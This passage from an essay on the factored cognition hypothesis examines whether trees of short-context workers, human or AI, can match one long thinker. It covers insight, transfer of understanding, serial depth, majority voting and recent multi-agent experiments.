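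Some of the findings favor the second pair. Breaks helped more after longer preparation and less when people spent them on a demanding task, which would be odd if breaks helped only by making people forget. But Li and colleagues note that longer preparation may also let people exhaust the obvious approaches, which pushes them toward a new one. A tree of workers could get part of that benefit from a good list of what earlier workers had tried. The experiments can't settle the matter for research, where preparation lasts for months or years.

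### Knowing a good idea when it appears

Search and fresh minds both produce many candidate representations, and somebody has to pick out the good one. In the puzzles this takes seconds, because the new representation leads straight to an answer that anyone can check. Suppose a tree produces 10,000 candidates for a harder problem. If one worker can test each in 15 minutes, testing them all takes 2,500 hours. If each needs a year of development before anyone can judge it, testing them all takes 20 million hours.

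An immersed researcher seems to avoid much of this work because she can feel that an idea fits. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) suggest that the sudden feeling of insight may itself make people trust a solution. The feeling is some evidence that the solution is right. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people tried to work out how 32 magic tricks were done, and the solutions they credited to insight were more accurate than the others. But as with an expert's intuition, the next worker can't tell how much to trust the researcher's feeling.

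### Erdős problem 1196

A mathematical result from 2026 combines a fresh start, an unexpected representation and an answer that people could check. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. Examples include the primes and the numbers from 101 to 200. Paul Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are very large, this sum can exceed 1 by at most a negligible amount. Before this result, the best proven bound was about 1.399.

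The new method uses a random path that starts at an enormous number and keeps dividing by factors until it reaches 1. Every number on the path divides the ones before it, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once. The chances of visiting each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If the chance of visiting a is close to 1/(a log a), the conjecture follows.

The proof depends on how the path chooses its steps. Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. The new path can divide n by any prime power that divides it, and chooses each power of a prime p with probability log p/log n. From 12 it can go to 6 or to 3, each with probability log 2/log 12, or 28 percent, or to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, or 44 percent. With these probabilities, the path visits each number almost exactly as often as the proof needs.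 Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) write in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that researchers seem to have overlooked this method since a 1935 paper by Erdős, although the paper's announcement describes it as very natural in retrospect.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof in a single autonomous run started by Liam Price, an amateur. The run took about 80 minutes, plus 30 for writing up the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price told the model not to search the internet and asked for creative and novel elements, according to a copy of the prompt in the forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, posted by pr337h4m. Nobody split the problem into subquestions for the model. The system may have followed several lines of thought in parallel internally, but this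 was one long attempt at the whole problem, so it was not an example of factored cognition.

It is also a poor example of long immersion. Jared Lichtman, who had proved the 1.399 bound, had worked on the problem for years and followed the usual approach. The model had seen a great deal of mathematics in training but had spent no time on this problem, which may have helped it. So an insight that immersed experts had missed didn't require months of work on the problem, though it may still have required more unbroken thinking than a short-context worker gets. One success is weak evidence of how often this works, because nobody knows how many similar runs on open problems failed.

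The idea was in one sense easy to recognize, because it came with a complete proof, and the company Math Inc. formalized a version in Lean. It took experts to see what else the idea was good for. Alexeev and colleagues, including Lichtman and Terence Tao, used it to prove several other results, again with help from AI models. Another user applied it to a related Erdős question. In a comment on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858*, the user says that one prompt wasn't enough this time and that the result came from a messy back-and-forth with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro.

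## Building deep understanding across people with little context each

Most of what a student learns from a textbook can't fit into one sentence, though a new way of seeing a problem can. In his 2018 talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller said that problems for which people normally learn concepts over a long time would be particularly hard to solve with factored cognition. His example was an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has solved many simpler exercises and picked up concepts and habits that make this one manageable. The workers in a tree, with 15 minutes each, would have to solve it without any of them acquiring that background.

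### Eighty readers and one exercise

At 250 words a minute, which is fast for mathematics, a worker reads 3,750 words in 15 minutes. A 300,000-word book therefore needs 80 workers, or 40 for the half before the exercise. One student would need 20 hours to read the whole book, the same total as the 80 workers, so the reading itself isn't the difficulty.

But the student still remembers something of page 10 when she reaches page 200. Each of the 80 workers knows only one passage, and any of the 80 × 79/2 = 3,160 pairs of passages might be related. A worker needs 30 minutes to read two passages. To fit a pair into 15 minutes, the passages have to be half as long, which makes 160 passages and 12,720 pairs. Reading a pair then takes the full 15 minutes, so the worker has no time left to think about it.

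Stuhlmüller suggested replacing the student's learning with something written. Workers would translate the relevant parts of the book into nested structures of pointers that spell out what each statement means. Later workers could ask whether a statement with one meaning implies a statement with another. He offered this only as a starting point and said he wasn't entirely sure how to do it.

A standard exercise from algebra shows what such a structure would contain. A group is a collection of elements with an operation that combines any two of them. It doesn't matter where you put the brackets, one element e changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that takes it back to e. The exercise is to show that if every element combined with itself gives e, then the order never matters, so that xy = yx. In the nested version, the word "group" is a pointer to these rules, and each rule has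 pointers to the terms it uses. The proof takes three steps:

1. Any element combined with itself gives e, so (xy)(xy) = e.
2. Put x in front of both sides. The two x's at the start cancel, which leaves yxy = x.
3. Put y at the end of both sides. The two y's at the end cancel, which leaves yx = xy.

All of this follows from the definitions, but they don't suggest applying the rule to xy instead of to x or y. A student who has done ten similar exercises will do that out of habit. A tree of people who lack the habit can easily make up for it here, because they have only a few short expressions to try.

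Later in the book, there are more concepts to choose from, and they rest on more layers of earlier ones. If every definition uses three earlier terms and the layers go eight deep, writing out one concept in full takes 3⁸ = 6,561 basic terms. With pointers, nobody has to read them all, but a worker still has to know which pointers to open. Someone who has learned the concept rarely needs to open any, because she remembers typical examples and common mistakes and has a sense of which theorem might help. Workers could write this down too, but the record would soon be longer than the book, and a worker with 15 minutes would have to find the right line in it.

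### Having the facts and understanding them

Between them, the 80 readers have read the whole book, but that doesn't mean they understand it. The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that we mainly understand a whole body of information, grasping its parts in relation to each other, rather than one fact at a time. The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities, such as following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and working out what happens in a similar case.

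The last of these is easy to test on the exercise. Suppose multiplying three copies of an element, instead of two, gives e. Does it still follow that the order never matters? It doesn't, because there is a group of 27 elements that meets this condition and in which the order does matter. Someone who understands the proof sees that step 2 fails because two x's no longer cancel, while someone who has only memorized the three steps can't tell where the change matters.

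By Elgin's standard, the readers have the parts but not the relations between them. Hills was describing individuals, but her list doesn't obviously require one person to have all the abilities. If a tree could explain the proof and handle the altered exercise, we could reasonably say that the tree understands. If understanding also requires a mind that grasps the explanation, the tree has the same problem as the Chinese Room Bureaucracy, a problem that threatened oversight but not competence.

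A tree and a student also differ in practice. Once the student understands the proof, the altered exercise takes her a minute. Understanding is so useful to people because it lets them get the next answer with little extra work. If a tree needs another thousand workers for every variation, it can get the answers, but it lacks this advantage.

### Inventing Hessian-free optimization

Christiano once challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that Christiano's scheme couldn't get past. In response, Yudkowsky imagined copies of a smart agent who each live for one day. Each copy knows only arithmetic in the morning and can get as far as understanding algebra by evening. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, unless they carried out the steps of a general AI program that none of them understood.

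Hessian-free optimization is a way to train neural networks. Training means adjusting a network's numbers, its parameters, so that its error falls. The simplest method measures how steeply the error changes with each parameter and takes a small step downhill. It works badly when the error is shaped like a long, narrow valley. Suppose there are two parameters, x and y, and the error is

50x² + ½y².

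The slope is 100x in one direction and y in the other. At x = 1 and y = 100, both slopes are 100, so the method changes both parameters by the same amount. But to reach the bottom, x has to fall by 1 and y by 100. If each step is a hundredth of the slope, x gets there in one step, while y takes about 460 steps to get down to 1. If the steps are more than twice that size, x overshoots by more each time.

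A better method also uses the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. In this example the curvature is 100 for x and 1 for y. Dividing each slope by its curvature gives 1 and 100, which are exactly the right changes. In a real network, changing one parameter also affects the slopes of the others, so the curvatures fill a table, the Hessian, with a row and a column for every parameter. For a million parameters, this table has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization gets much of the benefit without writing the table down. It measures how the slopes change after a tiny move in one direction, which takes about as much computation as measuring the slopes again. It then combines a series of these measurements into one good step.

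Yudkowsky admitted that the method had gone out of use. He chose it because it has no familiar counterpart. People can get a feel for curvature by thinking of acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor could explain this method well enough for someone to use it in an engineering design. Even if such a metaphor existed, he thought that somebody who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. That seems right, since a reader without calculus can probably follow the description above but couldn't build the method from it, and wouldn't have known there was anything to look for.

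### Christiano's replies

Besides proposing simple test tasks, Christiano said there was a good chance that people could learn to split even a task like this into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors." He said this in a comment under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that is evidently his, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, he said he thought not. He was happy with the progress overall but said it was much slower than he had hoped, even on physics problems he considered easier.

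Yudkowsky had earlier used calculus as his example, and Christiano replied that if people can formalize a piece of knowledge, they can distribute it. One worker can handle one constraint in a theory and a second worker another, while everyone else refers to the theory as whatever satisfies both. On this view, formal steps can reach the same conclusions as intuition, but more slowly, so a large enough tree can do without intuition.

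This is convincing for calculus as it exists today. The rule that the slope of x² is 2x fits on a card, and a worker can apply it without knowing where it came from. But mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they had satisfactory definitions of its basic concepts. They could formalize it because they already understood a lot about it. Christiano doesn't explain in his reply how people who know only arithmetic would see a need for the concept of a slope, or how they would recognize a good definition of it.

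Harmful searches are also a danger here, because workers who only manipulate a theory formally may not notice that it contains one. Christiano answered that they could examine the theory for such a search, as long as that examination can also be split into small tasks, so this defense of the hypothesis depends on the hypothesis holding for the examination.

### How long it takes to catch up

Another commenter doubted that workers could split up a problem such as uploading a human brain to a computer. Christiano asked whether he really thought 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could, but he didn't think 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week unless they became human transistors.

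His reason was the time it takes to catch up. He guessed that a scientist with a week might spend a day or two learning what the others had found, and could then add something. If catching up takes time c and each worker has time T, the share of her time left for new work is

1 − c/T.

A worker who has a week and spends two days reading earlier notes still has 71 percent of the time left for new work. But if a worker has only 15 minutes, no time is left once the notes take 15 minutes to read, and hiring more workers doesn't change that. The notes also keep growing when a project goes well. Another commenter imagined a scientist who spends her whole week digesting what has happened so far, then vanishes and is replaced by another who does the same.

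The time needed to catch up can also shrink, because people get better at explaining things. Students now learn in a year or two what took mathematicians generations to work out. Christiano's own answer was that no worker needs to catch up on everything, because the tree can spread the state of the project over many people. He accepted that nobody yet knew whether this would work.

### The expert who has left the meeting

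Even if each worker needs only a small part of the knowledge, somebody has to notice when a part becomes relevant. Byrnes, the engineer who doubted that a laser device could be designed through small tasks, thinks of understanding as a huge number of small routines in the brain. Most are inactive most of the time, but each is triggered by situations where it is useful.

His example is the rule that Python programs run the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule isn't quite true, but a programmer can rely on it because other things she knows will come to mind when it fails. If she writes a file path, she remembers that the two systems handle paths differently, and she remembers other differences when she writes code for a graphical interface.

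Byrnes contrasts factored cognition with a good team meeting, where you may say nothing for half an hour, then speak up when a colleague suggests an idea that you tried last week without success. In factored cognition, he says, you present your report and leave, so you can't add something important later. He calls himself cautiously pessimistic, but doesn't claim that the problem is unsolvable.

A better report can't completely solve it. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, gives a simple argument. Call a worker's full history H and her summary C(H). Because a summary leaves things out, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

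C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

If a later question depends on a difference that a summary leaves out, nobody can answer it from the summary. The summary's writer can be sure to keep that difference only if they already know what will matter later.

#### An index, standing questions and rereading

Workers could keep an index of everything earlier workers found. This helps a programmer who wonders whether file paths are a problem and looks them up, but not one who doesn't know that file paths could be a problem.

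They could also leave standing questions, such as "Does this step build a file path?", for others to check at every new step. With 1,000 standing questions, a plan of 10,000 steps needs 10 million checks. If each worker can do 100 checks in 15 minutes, that takes 100,000 workers, about a tenth of the million-worker tree. This is feasible, but it only catches problems that somebody foresaw and described in words that fit the new case.

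The most promising remedy is to consult the sources again at each step. The original 80 readers remember nothing, but 80 new ones can reread the book, each checking one passage for anything relevant to the latest step. For 1,000 steps, this takes 80,000 workers and 20,000 hours. The argument in *KVMem* no longer applies, because these workers know what the information is for.

Rereading takes more workers when the relevant fact only appears when two passages are read together. Checking all 12,720 pairs at each of 1,000 steps takes about 12.7 million workers. A reader can also report only what she recognizes as relevant. A lemma on page 50 may look useless to someone who has never learned the theorem on page 150 that connects it to the problem.

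### Notes from one AI agent to the next

AI agents now face a version of this problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks produce more than that. According to *Slipstream* (2026), the dominant approach for long-running agents is now compaction, in which a model summarizes the work so far and continues as if the summary were the full history.

*RECAP* (2026) includes a typical request for such a summary, which must cover progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any critical data for another agent that will resume the task. That agent also gets the original task and the latest exchange, and nothing else. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), 98.3 percent of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length didn't fit the available space. The agents had to continue from a short fragment of their history.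 They repeated work they had already finished, and the average turns per task rose from 22 to 30.

That was a technical fault, so it doesn't show how much a proper note can convey. Liu (2026) measured this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. An attempt, or "life," ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or makes a fatal mistake. Without help, the model used to test the worlds reached the goal in 0.6 percent of lives. With a note of at most 300 characters that stated the rules, it succeeded in 95.8 percent. So the knowledge needed for each of these worlds fits in 300 characters.

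In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives in a row and remembered everything. In a second, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain of agents. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

Liu also varied what the agents could see:

| What the next player gets | What the writer of the note has seen | Result |
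|---|---|---|
| The complete record of all earlier lives | No note needed | As good as one agent with a full memory |
| A 300-character note | The complete record of all earlier lives | Recovers 70 to 82 percent of the loss, in the worlds where it was largest |
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | The full loss |

Changing the player therefore caused no loss, and the short note caused relatively little. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. A rule that is apparent only across several lives never gets into the notes, because no writer sees enough lives to discover it. Asking the writers to record their evidence, revise the old note or keep a list of confirmed and open points made little difference.

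This is a problem for chains of workers with little context. The remedy that worked was to let the writer read everything, which a worker in Ought's scheme can't do. Eight short games fit into one model's context, but a year of research doesn't. The loss also depended on how hard the world was. It disappeared when a model could work out the world within two lives, and when it couldn't work it out at all. Stronger models also lost knowledge, but only in harder worlds.

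Liu's worlds are artificial, and his paper is a single-author preprint. People may also do better than his models. He based his design on an experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But a game someone can grasp in two lives is much closer to a good puzzle than to a mathematics course.

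### Fresh contexts and recursive calls

In a tree, a model passes work down to fresh copies of itself instead of on to a successor. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. A model split each question into subquestions. It got 85.6 percent of the original questions right when it answered the subquestions in one continuous context, and 81.8 percent when it answered each in a fresh context. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it got 86.0 percent.

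Isolation thus lowered accuracy by nearly four percentage points, even though the questions were short and half came from tests the researchers chose because they suit this method. But the stated reasoning became a better guide to how the model reached its answer. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6 percent of the time with fresh contexts, compared with 9.6 percent with ordinary reasoning. Misleading hints in the question, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, also did less harm, because a copy asked only about something like the size of a kangaroo's pouch was not given the hint.

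More recent systems let the model determine how to split its material. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model and give the model a reference to it. The model writes code to read parts of the text and can call fresh copies of a model on any piece. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design even closer to Ought's workspace, in which the model receives only the current subproblem and returns only its answer.

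Zhang and colleagues' most impressive result is on a task that depends on nearly all pairs of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, although the list fit easily into its context, and a version that worked from summaries did no better. The score was 58 with one level of recursive calls and 76 with three. In this task, a copy can give each entry a short label, such as what kind of question it is, and ordinary code can then compare the labels. The result doesn't show how to handle the 3,160 pairs of passages, because no one knows how to label a passage in a mathematics book so that a program can tell which other passages it is relevant to.

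Recursion didn't always help. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, answered 66 percent of questions about large programs correctly when it could only write code and look things up. Its score fell to 56 percent with one level of recursive calls and 44 percent with three. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often made coding errors, which the extra levels passed on.

They also tried a set of hard reasoning problems made up of connected subproblems. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 26.0 percent by itself and 5.6 percent with recursive calls. When the researchers added hints on how to split the problems, the score rose to 32.0 percent. The pattern was the same on the computer science problems, where the model scored 40.4 percent by itself, 11.0 percent with recursive calls and 46.0 percent with hints. The model was evidently much better at using a good decomposition of these problems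 than at finding one.

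## Long chains of dependent reasoning

Even with a good plan, workers may not be able to divide a problem if each step needs the result of the one before. The serial depth of a problem is the length of its longest chain of such steps. A long chain can cause three problems for a tree of workers: they have to wait for each other, they have to pass on whatever the next step depends on, and their mistakes accumulate. Waiting is the most obvious problem, but it does the least damage to the hypothesis.

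### Steps that have to wait

Adding up a list can be done in parallel, though it looks serial. One worker keeping a running total of 1,024 numbers needs 1,023 additions in a row. But the order of the additions doesn't affect the total, so 512 workers can add one pair each, 256 can add those results in pairs, and so on. This still takes 1,023 additions, but they fit into 10 rounds, so the serial depth is only 10.

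Repeated squaring is different. Take a number, square it, keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N, and do the same with the result. If N is 3,233 and you start from 2, you get

2 → 4 → 16 → 256 → 876 → 1,155 → 2,029.

Suppose each number in a sequence is the remainder when the square of the previous number is divided by N. If N has hundreds of digits and its prime factors are secret, nobody knows how to reach the millionth number much sooner than by doing a million squarings in order. Extra workers can split up each squaring, but they can't start the next one until it is finished. Someone who knows the factors can get the same answer with a few thousand multiplications, so a problem's depth (the number of steps that must be done in order) can depend on what people know about it.

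In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many practical problems are inherently serial. They call a problem parallel if a circuit of manageable size can solve it in a number of layers that grows far more slowly than the problem, and inherently serial otherwise. One of their examples is Rule 110, which produces rows of black and white cells, each row from the one above. A cell's color depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbors. Eight simple rules cover every case, but to find the color of a cell many rows down, you generally have to work out the rows in between. They think much mathematical reasoning, planning and physical simulation is also inherently serial, and conclude that adding parallel computing power won't be enough for these tasks.

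Their argument is theoretical and assumes that some problems computers can solve efficiently are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproven. It also concerns the worst case, so many of the instances people meet in practice may have shortcuts or good approximate answers.

Even if they are right, serial depth alone doesn't refute the factored cognition hypothesis, because a person working alone has to take the steps in order too. A relay of 8,000 workers with 15 minutes each gets through as many steps as one person working a 2,000-hour year, in the same total time. A shallow tree can also handle a long chain, because a worker can ask "What do you get if you start from 876 and square 10,000 times?" and copy the reply into her next question. If each worker asks 100 such questions in sequence, the three-level tree of 1,010,101 workers can do a million squarings in order. Serial depth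 makes the work take longer, but the hypothesis is about competence rather than speed, and in Ought's thought experiment the copies answer instantly anyway.

It matters even less for checking. If somebody supplies every intermediate result, a million workers can each check one squaring at the same time. In principle, workers could also find the results by guessing whole sequences and checking them in parallel. But as Liu and colleagues point out for a similar problem, the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

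### Amdahl's law

Waiting does matter to anyone who wants an answer by a certain date. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits how much faster a group can be than one worker:

speed-up = 1/[(1 − p) + p/s],

where p is the share of the work that people can do at the same time and s is the number of workers. If a tenth of the work is serial, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one and 100 workers are 9.2 times as fast, but no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast. A project that takes one person 2,000 hours will always take at least 200.

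Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, which the researchers had already assigned to particular agents. In the highly parallel version 18 of the tasks were independent, and in the highly serial version 16 depended on each other. Teams gained almost no speed on the serial version. On the parallel version they were on average 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, significantly below the limit set by the law. The shortfall came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, considered separately, didn't fall significantly short.

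### What a worker has to hand over

A relay works only if each worker can tell the next one everything the remaining steps depend on. In repeated squaring, that is the latest number, how many squarings are left, and N. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle needs only a little more. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had AI agents make one move each. Each agent received the position of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy, and didn't need to know anything else about the earlier moves.

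A hard Sudoku already requires a longer note. If a worker guesses that a square contains a 7, her successors need to know that this was a guess and which other numbers she derived from it. Otherwise they can't undo the guess and those numbers if they reach a contradiction.

In research, the notes can keep growing until reading them takes a worker's whole 15 minutes. If every worker in the year-long relay adds 50 words that later workers need, this happens after 75 of the 8,000 workers.

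Pointers solve this problem if each step uses only a small part of the information. A bank may have a million accounts, but a transfer changes only two, so the worker opens two pointers and ignores the rest. Pointers don't help much if a step depends on a large part of the information, or if nobody can tell which part it depends on. A detective who gets a new clue may have to reconsider any of 500 witness statements. Workers would then need a whole tree for a single step of the chain, which would help only if that step can itself be split.

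When there are very few possible situations, workers don't have to wait for the note. If a ball is under one of three cups and somebody swaps the cups 1,000 times, ten workers can each study 100 swaps at the same time. The worker with the last 100 doesn't know where the ball will be when her part begins, but she can report where it would end up from each of the three cups. Another worker can then combine the ten reports in a minute.

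Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for systems of language models in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. With N steps and w agents, the time can fall from N to roughly N/w + log w, though the agents have to send more messages. The method depends on having few situations to cover. In the Tower of Hanoi, a worker who listed every position would need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, lines.

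The same paper shows that adding agents doesn't speed up some chains. If each fact is known by a different agent and the question is who employs the sister of Anna's doctor, nobody can look up the sister before learning who the doctor is. In the worst case, a question with k such links needs about k rounds, however many agents share the facts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that one agent can always do the job of several with about the same total work. Dividing a task can therefore save time or make room for more material, but it can't greatly reduce the total work.

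### Errors and votes

If each step has a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that 100 steps are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A person working alone has this problem too, but she may remember enough of the earlier steps to notice that something has gone wrong.

A tree can instead have three workers do each step independently and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

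3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

All 100 steps then succeed about 97 percent of the time.

With a million steps, this would still leave about 300 errors. Meyerson and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule, in which agents keep voting on a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the chance of getting through s steps without an error is

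[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

For p = 0.99 and the 1,048,575 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a lead of three votes gives a 34 percent chance of success and a lead of four gives 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so keeping a long chain reliable takes surprisingly few extra votes per step.

Meyerson and colleagues' system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The model made so few mistakes on single moves that a lead of three votes was enough. The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. In earlier tests, much stronger models had almost always failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

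Short tasks have an advantage here because voting works best on small steps. Two agents who each make 1,000 moves will rarely produce the same sequence, even if both are good. By the paper's formulas, with p = 0.99, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

But the agents didn't have to work out the strategy, because the prompt contained it. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight, and leave open whether some important problems can't be split like this, or can't be split at a reasonable cost. Voting is also harder when answers don't have to match word for word. If 20 workers suggest 20 different approaches to a proof, somebody has to decide which approaches are essentially the same and whether the most popular one is any good.

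### When every worker fails at the same step

The calculations above assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the workers always get the same 99 of the 100 steps right and always get the other one wrong. Their accuracy per step is still 99 percent, but the chain always fails. Having a thousand workers vote on the bad step would not fix it, and would make them more confident in the wrong answer.

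Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a similar pattern in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of n pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Again the model received the strategy and made each move in a separate call, seeing only the current position. With 11 pieces on each side, or 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14 percent of runs without voting and 76 percent with it. With 12 pieces on each side, or 168 moves, the figures were 0 and 16 percent.

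Voting failed on Checkers Jumping, which took fewer than 200 moves, although it had worked on the Tower of Hanoi, which took more than a million. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model was usually right at each move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, so the wrong answer tended to win the vote on those moves.

Pushkin and Abbé responded by giving each call slightly more of the problem. When the first votes on a move disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves, which may reveal that the current move leads to a contradiction. The system also uses predictions that start one position earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved all puzzles with 11 pieces, 56 percent of those with 12 and 76 percent of those with 13. If the first votes all agree, the system accepts the move without looking ahead, so it can't catch a mistake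 that every call makes.

Different models tended to fail on different moves, so combining them could help, just as people with different backgrounds could help with insight puzzles.

### One hour or a hundred years

Harth compares a person who has one hour at the top of an HCH tree with a person who thinks about the same question for a hundred years. Both split the problem into parts, so that can't be the difference between them. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in her head will probably work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 first, and the long thinker does the same with harder questions. Both can also change their plans whenever they get an answer.

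But the long thinker can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, while the person with an hour can ask perhaps 60 questions. The long thinker also keeps what she learns while working on each answer, whereas the person with an hour learns only what her helpers write down, and the helpers know only what she put in the question.

Harth uses a rough model to show why the number of questions matters. People ask better questions as they understand more, so he supposes that each answer multiplies their progress by a fixed factor of 1 + c, which gives (1 + c)ᵗ after t questions. If each answer from the tree adds 10 percent, an hour of 60 questions multiplies progress by 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300. The long thinker may gain only a thousandth as much from each question, because she spends only a few seconds on it. If she asks one every ten seconds, she catches up after about 57,000 questions,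 or 159 hours, with more than 99 years left.

Progress doesn't compound forever, and Harth presents the model only as an approximation. A defender of the hypothesis can also object that the work needn't stop after an hour. Before her time runs out, the worker at the top can write down what she has learned and ask somebody else to continue. A long relay of workers could alternate between asking and answering as often as the long thinker does. How well the relay compares with the long thinker would then depend mainly on how much of their understanding the workers can pass on in writing.

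Harth doubts that workers can pass on enough of what they know. A worker who asks "What should we look into next, given what we know?" has to include that knowledge, and then the question is no longer a small, independent task. He also says that some early drafts of his own essays answered questions that turned out not to be useful, and that he realized this only by writing them. Someone who received just the finished answers might never have realized it.

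Christiano envisions HCH matching a person who thinks for a long time "if all goes well," but he says nobody knows whether it will. He adds that it isn't clear what it would mean for a person to think for 10,000 years, or whether such a person would still want what we want.

In the same discussion, another participant illustrated the hope with the example of choosing where to buy a house. Copies of the buyer could each examine one feature of one neighborhood, such as safety or price, and others could combine their reports. This is plausible, but the task has very little serial depth, since the copy who looks into crime in one neighborhood doesn't need to know what another learned about parks. The example is therefore weak evidence about research, where today's question may not have made sense a month ago.

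### One long context or many short ones

AI models that reason at length before answering are the nearest thing to Harth's long thinker that researchers can test, because they can look back at their earlier steps. Liu and colleagues report a comparison by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) on four sets of mathematics problems. A model could use a given amount of text either for one long chain of reasoning or for several shorter ones followed by a majority vote. The long chain consistently did better. This suggests that on such problems, further thinking that builds on earlier steps helps more than starting again. The comparison doesn't test factored cognition, because each of the shorter chains attempted the whole problem.

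A long context also has a drawback, because earlier mistakes and irrelevant details stay in it. Pushkin and Abbé compared making a separate call for each move with two methods that divide the work less. In one, the model wrote the whole solution in a single response. In the other, it made as many moves as it could and then started again from the current position. Separate calls generally worked best. The main exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on the larger puzzles when it could make several moves before starting again.

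Whether splitting helps can also depend on the size of the problem. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, asked Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list. The model chose how to split the task, and one subquestion could use the answer to another. Splitting did better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a similar amount of computation, but only on lists longer than about five to seven words.

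The reason is that splitting introduces mistakes of its own. Suppose a model divides a problem in two correctly 95 percent of the time, solves each half 98 percent of the time, and combines the answers correctly 95 percent of the time. It then succeeds in

0.95 × 0.98² × 0.95 ≈ 87 percent

of cases, so splitting is worthwhile only if the model would do worse than that on the whole problem. As models get better at long problems, the point at which splitting pays off may move further away. In the experiment with word lists, mistakes in the subproblems often carried over into the final answer, although the model had permission to correct them when it combined the results.

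The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, so each team member could take fewer steps. The results differed most between financial analysis and PlanCraft, a test in which agents make objects in the game Minecraft.

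| Organization | Success in financial analysis | Success in PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Separate agents whose reports are simply joined together | about 55% | 17.0% |
| A coordinator who assigns and combines the work | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Agents who discuss the problem with each other | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| A coordinator plus some discussion | 60.4% | 34.6% |

In financial analysis, agents could examine different sources at the same time. In PlanCraft, each move depends on the state left by the previous one. Every kind of team did much worse there than a single agent, and the most isolated agents did worst. Results on other kinds of tasks are less clear. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents had no consistent effect on logical reasoning, though accuracy on college computer science questions, which was 56.86 percent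 with one agent, fell as the team grew.

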